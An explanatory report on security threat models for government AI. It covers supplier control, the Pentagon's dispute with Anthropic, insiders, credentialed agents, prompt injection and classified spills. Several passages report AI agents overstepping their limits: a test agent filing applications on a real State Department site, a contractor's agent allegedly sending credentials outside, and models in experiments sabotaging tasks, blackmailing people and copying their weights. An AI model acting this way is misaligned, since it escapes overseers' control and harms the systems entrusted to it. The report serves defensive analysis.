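Hosting and support create a more familiar problem because someone has to maintain the servers. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held sensitive unclassified data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Because the department restricts who may work on these systems, the engineers gave instructions to "digital escorts", US workers with clearances, who entered the commands.

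ProPublica found that many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. An escort who can't tell a routine firewall change from a harmful one is only typing in the engineer's commands. The arrangement satisfied a rule about who may touch the system, but an engineer in another country decided what the escort did with that access. Chinese law gives the state wide powers to demand help from people and companies on its territory, so an engineer there might have had little choice if the security services had asked.

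Microsoft said it followed US government requirements and that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data. Within days of the report, it stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had left anything behind. ProPublica did not report any sabotage.

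Commercial customers routinely accept the same kind of support because engineers in several time zones can repair their servers at any hour. Our pump maker would probably never ask where those engineers live. A military threat model should cover where they live and whether anyone in the chain understands the commands well enough to refuse one.

### Availability, and the right to switch a model off

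Availability means that authorized people can use a system when they need it. Security engineers treat it as a security property, alongside keeping information secret and correct, because an attacker who can't read or alter a system may still gain by stopping it. A supplier can cause the same loss without hostile intent, by going bankrupt, retiring an old version or following a court order. A partial loss can be worse than a complete one, because staff may work for weeks with a slightly less capable model without noticing the change, while they would notice at once if it stopped answering.

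The usual terms of a cloud service give the supplier a good deal of control. It can retire a version after giving notice, adjust its filters, suspend a customer that appears to break its rules and compensate for an outage with a credit on the next bill. This also affects government customers on commercial terms. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because its safeguards flagged questions about dangerous diseases. The agency needed Anthropic's help to fix this.

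President Trump ruled out much of this control for national-security systems in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also ensure that nobody can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against such policies, but allows waivers of up to a year.

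The section concerns what a supplier can do, regardless of what it intends, so a promise not to switch the model off may not be enough if the supplier still can. The simplest way to comply is to run the model on government-controlled machines that the supplier can't reach, as with Claude Gov. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, not a foreign intelligence service that poisons the training data. If neither the developer nor the agency can detect the poisoning, the government can't know about the modification, let alone approve it.

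A week after Trump signed the memorandum, another part of his administration showed how quickly users can lose access to a commercial model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. It had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

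*Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific reason, but it understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that someone had used to find software flaws. The company called the flaws minor and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reports. Some US organizations had regained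 access to Mythos 5 earlier under a separate government approval.

Customers had done nothing wrong, and they couldn't restore the service. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that such controls can also apply to a business without its realizing it, if its internal tools automatically send requests to a restricted model or its foreign staff can use one. An agency with its own isolated copy of a model would be safer, since the supplier couldn't turn that copy off remotely. Section 2(c) names companies and adversaries, but the order that stopped Fable and Mythos came from the US government.

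An agency can also guard against being cut off by a supplier by using a model with published weights. As Zingg and colleagues point out, nobody can withdraw such a model from a user who has a copy and enough computing power to run it. But an attacker can download the same weights, study them and prepare attacks against the exact model the agency runs.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The argument over who controls a military model reached the courts in March 2026. Anthropic's contract terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't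 see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company and formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes in early March. The department's chief information officer gave staff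 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The Pentagon argues that elected and appointed officials decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. If a company believes some lawful missions are wrong, it might train the next version of its model to refuse them, and commanders might find out only in the middle of an operation. The department also said it could no longer trust Anthropic after what it called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful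 military uses.

Anthropic replies that it knows how its model fails. It told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions without a person in charge, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't foresee when they wrote existing law. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation and offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, a company that states its limits openly before signing is the opposite of a saboteur. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond first.

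On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused the first statute, section 3252 of title 10, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The government had at first relied on a claim that Anthropic kept secret access to deployed models, but later backed away from it. Officials had also kept negotiating with the company after designating it, and were discussing work with its Mythos model. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She added that the department could still choose another supplier.

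On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation in this sense. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

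Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Many outsiders have sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, later joined other former security officials in asking for a rehearing. They argue that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI.

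There is no public evidence that Claude Gov has a hidden off switch. Concern about future versions is more reasonable, because a developer decides what its next model will refuse, but this applies to every supplier that trains refusals into its models, including those now replacing Anthropic. An agency can reduce the risk without a finding that its supplier is dangerous, by testing each version before installing it, keeping the old one and having a second supplier ready. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the act against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

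For now, one designation is void but the other is in force. Contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the department, though the appeals ruling doesn't bar the company from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case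 Next?*).

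## Insiders with security clearances, and agents that use their credentials

The agency's own staff can do harm with a model even if the supplier delivers a sound one and never switches it off. A cleared insider is a person with a clearance and authorized access who causes harm on purpose, under coercion or through carelessness. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar definition from the government's National Insider Threat Task Force. That definition covers harm caused "wittingly or unwittingly".

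### Four kinds of insider

A spy passes secrets to a foreign government, often for years. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, gave counterintelligence files to Moscow on and off for two decades. A leaker gives information to people outside government, as Chelsea Manning did when she sent intelligence reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks. A coerced employee cooperates because someone has threatened his family or knows something he wants to hide. A careless employee means no harm and may only want to finish a task at home.

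Some real cases fit none of these descriptions well. Harold Martin, who worked for a contractor to several agencies, hoarded classified papers and drives in his house and car, but prosecutors never charged him with passing them to anyone.

| Kind | Usual motive | Counterpart in a business | Penalty in government | Penalty in business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | Money, ideology, resentment | An engineer who steals designs for a rival or a foreign state | Up to life in prison, or death in some cases | Up to 10 years for stealing trade secrets, or 15 if the theft benefits a foreign government |
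| Leaker | Conviction, grievance, a wish to impress | An employee who gives internal documents to a reporter | Up to 10 years per count | Usually dismissal or a lawsuit, though the law protects some whistleblowers |
| Coerced employee | Fear | A clerk whom criminals blackmail for a password | The same offences as a spy, perhaps with a lighter sentence | Dismissal or prosecution, unless the employer sees the clerk as a victim |
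| Careless employee | Convenience, hurry | An engineer who pastes a contract into a free chatbot | Retraining or loss of the clearance, and very rarely prosecution | A warning or dismissal |

The government knows far more about its staff than a business does. An applicant for a clearance has to list debts, foreign relatives and past addresses, and investigators may interview the neighbours. Much of this is meant to find people a hostile intelligence service could pressure. Automated checks of public and government records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Our pump maker would probably ask for references and perhaps check for a criminal record, and employment law limits how much further it could go.

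Agencies must also monitor what users do on all classified networks. A private firm can monitor its staff, but it has to consider privacy law and the risk that employees will resign. Advice for the two is otherwise similar. In 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated its insider-threat guide for organizations of all kinds, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*. The guide recommends tracking access to the most valuable files and approaching troubled employees before they do harm. It now also covers outsiders who use AI to deceive staff, which could turn a loyal employee into an unwitting insider.

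Long prison sentences do little to prevent carelessness, and chatbots may encourage it. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* cites research that people often reveal more to a conversational program than to another person or a questionnaire. The article argues that security discipline weakens as people get used to chatting with the program every day. The research covered personal disclosures, so it is only indirect evidence about how a trained officer would handle sensitive information such as a supply plan.

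It can also be hard to tell who was careless. After criminals breached the FBI's jobs website, the bureau removed the contractor who had failed to install a patch. But in ITPro's *Accenture contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI breach*, David Neeson of the security firm Barrier Networks said the delay might have had a good reason, such as a risk to another critical system. If so, the bureau may have punished a technician for somebody else's decision.

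### Jack Teixeira's clearance

Jack Teixeira was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer and communications equipment for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He held a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information, because the equipment carried such material. He read reports on the war in Ukraine that his job didn't require him to read, and shared what he found on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. In March 2024 he pleaded guilty to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information, and that November a federal judge in Boston sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

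Memos that prosecutors filed in court show that his superiors saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. In October they ordered him to end his "deep dives" into it, and early in 2023 a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his work. He kept his access each time. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some superiors hadn't reported everything they knew because they feared security officials would overreact. The unit had also invited its technical staff to intelligence briefings to help them understand the mission, which probably made the limits less clear.

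Teixeira's clearance was valid throughout, but the computer systems let him open files he didn't need for his duties. His superiors enforced the need-to-know rule mainly by admonishing him.

According to the FBI's affidavit, the computers recorded Teixeira searching classified reporting for the word "leak" on 6 April 2023, the day the press first reported the disclosures. He was presumably checking whether investigators had identified him. Such records helped the FBI build its case, but nobody had used them to stop him in time.

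### What an assistant changes

Teixeira had to find, open and copy each document. At first he typed out what he had read, and later he took printed pages home and photographed them. An assistant with retrieval can do much of that work. If an analyst asks who has been telling the agency about a foreign port, the search program might find passages in thirty reports, and the model would combine them into one page without the analyst opening a single file. He could also memorize one page, which he couldn't do with thirty reports.

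Monitoring software that counts opened files and printed pages may record almost none of this. A log of the assistant's exchanges could reveal more, because a prompt often shows what the user wanted. An analyst can easily explain reading one report about the port as routine work, but would find it harder to explain asking the assistant to list every human source there and leave the analyst's name off the summary. Investigators need the log to include the user's identity, the prompt, the retrieved passages and the answer.

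Dishonest people are hard to find by searching these logs. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant and ten of them are dishonest. An automatic check that flags nine of those ten and 1% of everybody else would also flag about 100 honest people, so investigators would have to clear roughly eleven honest people for each dishonest one they caught. A careful spy would also be harder to flag, because he would phrase his questions like ordinary work.

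### One account for everyone, or each user's own permissions

An assistant needs an account to read the agency's files. The easiest option to build is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, with permission to read everything. The assistant then searches the whole archive for every user. Alternatively, it can search with the permissions of the user who is asking.

A hypothetical agency has an archive of 400,000 documents on a Top Secret network, and all 3,000 users of the network have Top Secret clearances. Everyone may read the general reference files. Twelve regional offices each have 20,000 documents for their own staff, and twenty compartments have 5,000 each. A dishonest analyst works in the Sahel office and belongs to one compartment.

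| Part of the archive | Documents | Reachable with the analyst's own permissions | Reachable through the all-access account |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reference | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Regional offices | 240,000 | 20,000 | 240,000 |
| Compartments | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 85,000 | 400,000 |

The service account gives the analyst 315,000 documents that he couldn't open himself. A filter that checked only the classification level wouldn't remove any of them, since he is cleared for Top Secret. The service account also gives every other user the same access. If a compartment has 40 members, normally only those 40 people could leak one of its files. With the all-access assistant, all 3,000 users could, so anyone investigating a leak would have 75 times as many suspects.

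The archive's own log would not help much, because it would show that the assistant had read the file but not who had asked it to. Only the assistant's log could link that person to the file. With per-user permissions, the archive can record the analyst's name in its log.

In the safer design, the analyst signs in and the assistant receives a temporary digital pass that identifies both of them. The archive checks the pass on every request and adds only passages the analyst may read to the model's context. Instructing the model not to reveal other people's files would be a much weaker protection, since their text would already be in the context. The archive's permissions also have to be accurate. If the search index uses an outdated copy of them, someone who has left a compartment can still read its files.

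Businesses face the same choice. The pump maker might accept an all-access account to launch its assistant a month earlier, but the agency can't do that under the disclosure rules.

Even the safer design leaves 85,000 documents within reach, though the analyst's duties may require only a few thousand. Before the assistant existed, the time needed to read the documents gave some protection. At five minutes per document and eight hours a day, reading them all would take about three and a half working years. If the analyst asks 100 questions a day and each retrieves passages from 20 documents, the assistant could go through that many in about two months. A daily limit of 200 documents would stretch this to 425 working days, but honest analysts would run into the limit during a crisis, when they need the assistant most.

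The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote guidance on AI agents with CISA, the NSA and other allied agencies. According to CISA's summary, organizations shouldn't give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. TechInformed reports that the guidance also recommends tying each agent's identity to an authorized role and rejecting any agent that isn't on a trusted register. The agencies prefer credentials that expire quickly, because a stolen one soon stops working.

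### Administrators and the vendor's staff

File permissions often don't stop a server's administrators from reading whatever it stores, including the AI assistant's log, even if they have no need-to-know. Edward Snowden did this kind of work as an NSA contractor, and Teixeira also had a technical job. An administrator could steal the prompts and retrieved passages in the log, so it needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive document it quotes.

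An agency can encrypt the log and give the keys to a security office that doesn't run the servers, so that reading a prompt takes two people. It can also record each time someone reads a prompt, on a machine the administrators can't alter. Both measures slow down repairs, and a firm the size of the pump maker may have only one administrator anyway.

The vendor's employees may also see prompts. Commercial services often keep prompts for a time to investigate abuse, and depending on the contract, staff may read the ones that a filter flags. If the pump maker's director asks about closing a factory, a vendor employee might read the question but would probably forget it. An agency can't rely on the employee forgetting, because anyone who reads classified text must have both a clearance and a need-to-know.

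Running the model on government machines keeps the vendor out most of the time. But when something breaks, the engineer who can fix it may need to see the prompt that caused the fault. A digital escort can watch the engineer work, but one escort who supervised Microsoft's foreign engineers said "we really can't tell" whether their work was malicious (ProPublica, *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*).

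### The agent on NIPRNet

On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor employed by Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Several intelligence agencies used the system, which held controlled unclassified information (CUI) and ran on the unclassified network NIPRNet. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, the contractor gave the agent their own login details so that it could write code and start cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it avoid the security checks in the normal login process. The agent reportedly ran for two months before anyone identified it and closed the security gap.

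WIRED's sources also believed that the agent had sent the contractor's credentials, other passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website. According to IBTimes UK, the standards agency NIST had earlier flagged the site as high-risk because a flaw could let attackers instruct a coding agent and steal credentials. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case.

The credential leak is less certain than some headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) notes that WIRED wrote only that the agent "appears" to have sent the data. Constantin's *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (2026) is equally cautious. But TechRadar's *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* treats the leak as confirmed, without citing further evidence.

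Accenture, which has nearly $605 million in Defense Department contracts, told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It didn't identify the investigators or make clear whether it was denying the connection, the transfer of data or both. The Pentagon declined to comment on its systems. The allegations are detailed, but the public can't identify the people who made them. The connection is easy to believe, since one person could set it up in minutes, but outsiders can't check what the agent sent.

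WIRED found no indication that hackers had reached a classified system. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told the magazine that harmful code could still reach one, because developers often test tools on the unclassified NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks. The code could behave normally on NIPRNet and cause harm only after the move. He also warned that an attacker can combine unclassified details to learn something classified. Williams inferred both risks, and nobody has reported finding malicious code.

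The sources said Accenture hadn't initially told the government, although contractors must report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. It's still unclear whether that rule applied here. Matt Triner, founder of the consultancy Hunter Strategy, thought such an incident would have to be reported. But he said contractors can fear losing work if they disclose a breach, a fear that commercial suppliers share.

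It isn't clear whether the contractor had a clearance. If the sources are right, the contractor was a careless insider who wanted to save time, and an engineer at the pump maker might well do the same. Both the firm and the Pentagon could change their passwords, and the firm could tell its customers, but the Pentagon can't quickly redesign a network whose map has leaked.

### Orders, injected text and uninstructed actions

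When an agent uses an employee's credentials, the system logs everything it does under the employee's name. Suppose the log shows that an analyst's account sent a personnel file to an outside server. The same entry could have at least three explanations. The analyst may have told his agent to send the file. An outsider may have hidden an instruction in a document that the agent read (prompt injection). Or the analyst may have asked for a backup, and the agent may have chosen the outside server by itself when the internal one was full.

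The right response depends on the source of the instruction. If the analyst gave the order, investigators should suspend his access and find out who else he works for. If the instruction was injected through a document, it is probably part of somebody's operation, so they need to find the document and every other agent that has read it. If the agent acted by itself, copies of the same model in other offices may do the same, and the agency may have to pause them all.

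On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. Uninstructed means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. Actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor therefore count as instructed. An action ordered by a dishonest analyst would seem to fall outside the definition too, whether the analyst counts as part of the operator or as an adversary.

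When the NSA (2026) announced the practices four days later, it described a control incident more loosely, as one in which agents take significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". That description would include an agent that obeyed an injected instruction, because the user never intended the agent to obey it. The narrower definition is more useful to an investigator because it separates an attack from a fault in the model.

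In a test at Anthropic, an agent acted outside its instructions although nobody had attacked it. The company had told it to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form, but the copy didn't work, so the agent went to the real website. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's tests produced twenty incomplete visa applications there, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were unharmed.

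The Accenture case is harder to classify. The agent was on NIPRNet because the contractor had reportedly told it to write and deploy code. The transfer to the website could have been a routine step in a tool the agent was using, the result of an injected instruction, or the agent's own choice. To find out, investigators would need the record of what the agent read and did. The agent ran under a personal account, so the contractor or Anthropic would probably have much of that record, and the Pentagon would have to ask for it.

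The October practices would make such an investigation easier. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they ask operators to give an agent only the access its task requires and to let it connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. Such a gateway should have blocked an unapproved website. The practices also ask operators to expect agents to frequently find mistakes in security settings, and to plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

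After an incident, the practices call for shutting down the affected agent, pausing similar ones and revoking any credentials they used. Operators should already have time-stamped logs that the agent can't alter, including records of requests the system refused. People should then confirm the main facts, using another developer's models as a further check. Before restarting the agent, the operator should replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

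Keeping the original record matters because repeating the task may not reproduce the mistake. Participants at a NIST workshop in May noted that an AI system can give different outputs in similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several services. NIST now plans to revise its general incident advice and examine what AI systems should log, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports.

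The practices mainly address organizations that train and test agents, though they may also apply to those that use them. An executive of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this leaves out most of the organizations an agent might harm. He also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act. He wants each agent to have its own short-lived credential and the systems it uses to keep their own logs. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, and the practices do call for revoking credentials after an incident. But his criticism applies to the Accenture report, because an agent with its own credential wouldn't have appeared in the logs as the contractor. An agency also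 needs to know which credentials exist before it can revoke them. Saul (2026), who leads incident response for Amazon's cloud customers, advises listing every service account, key and delegated token in advance.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, goes much further and advises against any agent that takes in untrusted data if it can also run code of its choosing or reach security-critical systems. That would rule out many of the agents an intelligence agency might want, though the agency could still use a model that only summarizes documents on an isolated machine.

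Pistillo and colleagues propose treating the model as an insider. Existing insider-threat programmes mostly refer to "a person", so they may not cover an agent with the same access. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, tried to blackmail people and attempted to copy their own weights elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that this behaviour in artificial tests doesn't mean models will do the same in ordinary use. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and deciding in advance which behaviour would justify revoking its access.

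Those are sensible precautions, but the claim that a model's risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from a human insider's overstates the similarity. A background investigation works because a person has a history, relatives and debts, and the threat of prison may deter him. None of this applies to a model. An agency can, however, run the same model through ten thousand trials before giving it access, which it can't do with an analyst. It also has to assume that a fault in one copy is present in every other copy.

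## Classified material in a prompt: where it travels and who may see the result

Even when an honest analyst uses an assistant that searches only the files she may read, the software in normal operation leaves copies of those files in places she never sees. The log is only one of these copies, and a threat model for a classified system has to account for them all.

### The copies one question leaves

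Suppose an analyst on a Top Secret network asks, "Which of the port director's deputies has met the Russian attaché since June?" Her request first reaches a gateway, a server that checks her identity and scans the text. Retrieval then adds twenty relevant passages to the context. The table shows the question's path through a typical system, though designs differ.

| Step | Copy it creates | Who could read it | How the copy goes away |
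|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | The question and answer, in memory and perhaps the browser's cache | The analyst; the device's administrators | Clearing the cache, then wiping or destroying the drive |
| Gateway | The whole request, sometimes in a security log | Gateway administrators; security staff | The log expires, and its backups expire later |
| Retrieval | The search query and a list of matching passages | Administrators of the index | The query log expires, but the source files stay |
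| Context | One text with the instructions, question, passages and earlier turns | Server administrators | The software discards it after the answer, unless a program saves it |
| Model's working memory | The context, and numbers computed from it, in the chips' memory | Administrators with enough privileges | Later work overwrites it |
| Answer | New text on the server and the screen | The analyst, and anyone she sends it to | Someone has to find and delete each copy |
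| Logs | The question, passages and answer, with a name and time | Investigators; administrators; on some commercial services, the vendor | The retention period ends |
| Saved conversation | All the earlier questions and answers | The analyst, and colleagues she shares it with | She deletes it, and the host later clears its own storage |
| Feedback data | Her rating of the answer, often with the exchange attached | Staff who improve the assistant, perhaps at the developer | Staff remove it from the data set, which can't undo any training already done on it |

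Encryption can protect the stored copies and the traffic between machines, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the text to process it. In a commentary for Federal News Network, Anand Kashyap, chief executive of the security company Fortanix, warns that an administrator could then read the prompt from memory, even on an air-gapped network. He recommends running the model inside a sealed part of the processor, where the data stays encrypted in memory. His company has a commercial interest in such protection, but the weakness he describes is real. Running the model this way would not protect the log, which another program writes afterwards.

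Some services save computing time by briefly storing the model's intermediate results and reusing them when another request begins with the same text. If users share that store, an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. The pump maker can probably ignore this risk, but an agency should keep a separate store for each group of users with the same access.

Deleting a conversation can also remove it from the analyst's screen while leaving copies in the log and the nightly backup. The agency may have to keep some of these copies, because federal records law limits what it can destroy and investigators may need the log.

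### Spills and ordinary data leaks

If the analyst typed her question into an unclassified assistant instead, she would cause a spill. The current definition, in NIST's glossary entry for *contamination*, covers any transfer of classified information or CUI onto a system not authorized to hold it. The 2015 definitions in NIST's entry for *spillage* mention only classified information. A spill can occur without an attacker and even if nobody reads the material. It can also happen between classified systems, for example when a Top Secret passage reaches the Secret network.

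The main rules come from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) and predate chatbots, but a Pentagon security checklist dated June 2026 still refers to them (STIG Viewer, *Security Incident/Spillage*, 2026). CNSS's *National Policy on Classified Information Spillage* (2006) treats every affected disk or device as classified at the level of the spilled information until the clean-up is complete. One Secret paragraph can therefore make an ordinary mail server Secret. Staff who handle the equipment also need clearances at that level, according to an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) procedure (2015).

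CNSS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) on Incidents and Spills* (2007) tells users not to delete or otherwise touch the spilled data, and to call a security officer with the right clearance. Investigators need to see where the information went. The office that owns the information must then accept the remedy. It can order the data erased, formally admit the accidental readers to the compartment, or decide to ignore the spill.

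CNSS's *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) lists fifteen questions for the formal inquiry, including who had access, where the information is now and whether it was properly classified. Investigators must also ask whether investigating further would increase the damage. Possible remedies range from ordinary deletion to giving up the hardware. If the spill stayed inside space the agency controls, the agency can usually isolate the machine and postpone wiping it until it leaves that space.

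Classified text is much harder to remove from a public chatbot. The instruction covers private systems, but where the government has no contract with the owner, it applies only "to the extent practical". An agency can't collect the disks from a data centre that serves millions of other people. It can ask the company to delete the text, but it has to identify the text without confirming more than necessary or spreading it further. Pasting the passage into a support request, for example, would create a second spill. A standard control in STIG Viewer's *Information Spillage Response* is to alert people through a channel that the spill didn't affect.

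When an engineer at the pump maker pastes a contract into a free chatbot, the firm has an easier job. It can change any exposed passwords, warn the customer and ask the provider to delete the conversation. It may owe damages for breaking a confidentiality clause. If the contract contained personal data covered by European privacy law, the firm may have 72 hours to tell a regulator. The firm's own staff can do most of this without anyone's permission.

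Privacy law often requires a company to tell the people affected by a leak, while the CNSS policy directs agencies to protect information about the spill itself from disclosure. An agency head must decide whether to refer a classified spill to the Justice Department, and must request a damage assessment if the spill affects intelligence work. Losing national defence information through gross negligence is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, although the government rarely prosecutes carelessness.

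### The documents CISA's acting director uploaded

In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. None of them was classified, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), which summarizes Politico's account. They were marked "for official use only", an older label for sensitive unclassified material. The CUI system was meant to replace that label, but a document that carries it doesn't necessarily qualify as CUI, so outsiders can't tell whether the upload met the current definition of a spill.

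The account relies on four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, who said that Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which most of the department's staff couldn't use, and that security software raised several alerts in the first week of August 2025. CISA's spokeswoman said he had permission to use the tool "with DHS controls in place" and last used it in mid-July. These dates conflict, and the public can't check them. A person with permission to use a chatbot may also still be barred from giving it certain documents.

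Senior officials reviewed whether the upload had caused harm, but their conclusions weren't public when TechRepublic wrote its article. In a letter of 5 February, Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala for the documents and the findings. He also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files.

The case is weak evidence about classified prompts, since it involved contracting papers and nobody has publicly shown that they reached an adversary. It is better evidence that convenience can draw officials to public tools. The head of the department's cybersecurity agency sought an exception to use the public chatbot even though the department had its own, which kept what users typed inside federal networks.

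### What label the answer should carry

On a classified network, the assistant may combine passages with different markings, so the software needs a rule for who may read the result. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organization MITRE developed a mathematical model of this problem for the US Air Force. Its two main rules are usually called "no read up" and "no write down". A person may not read information above their level of access, and a program that has read sensitive information may not write to a place with a lower label, where people with less access could read it.

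A label in this model has two parts, a level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. To label a mixture, the software takes the highest level present and every compartment present. Mathematicians call this the least upper bound, because it is the lowest label that dominates all the others:

(level 1, compartments 1) combined with (level 2, compartments 2) = (the higher level, all compartments from both)

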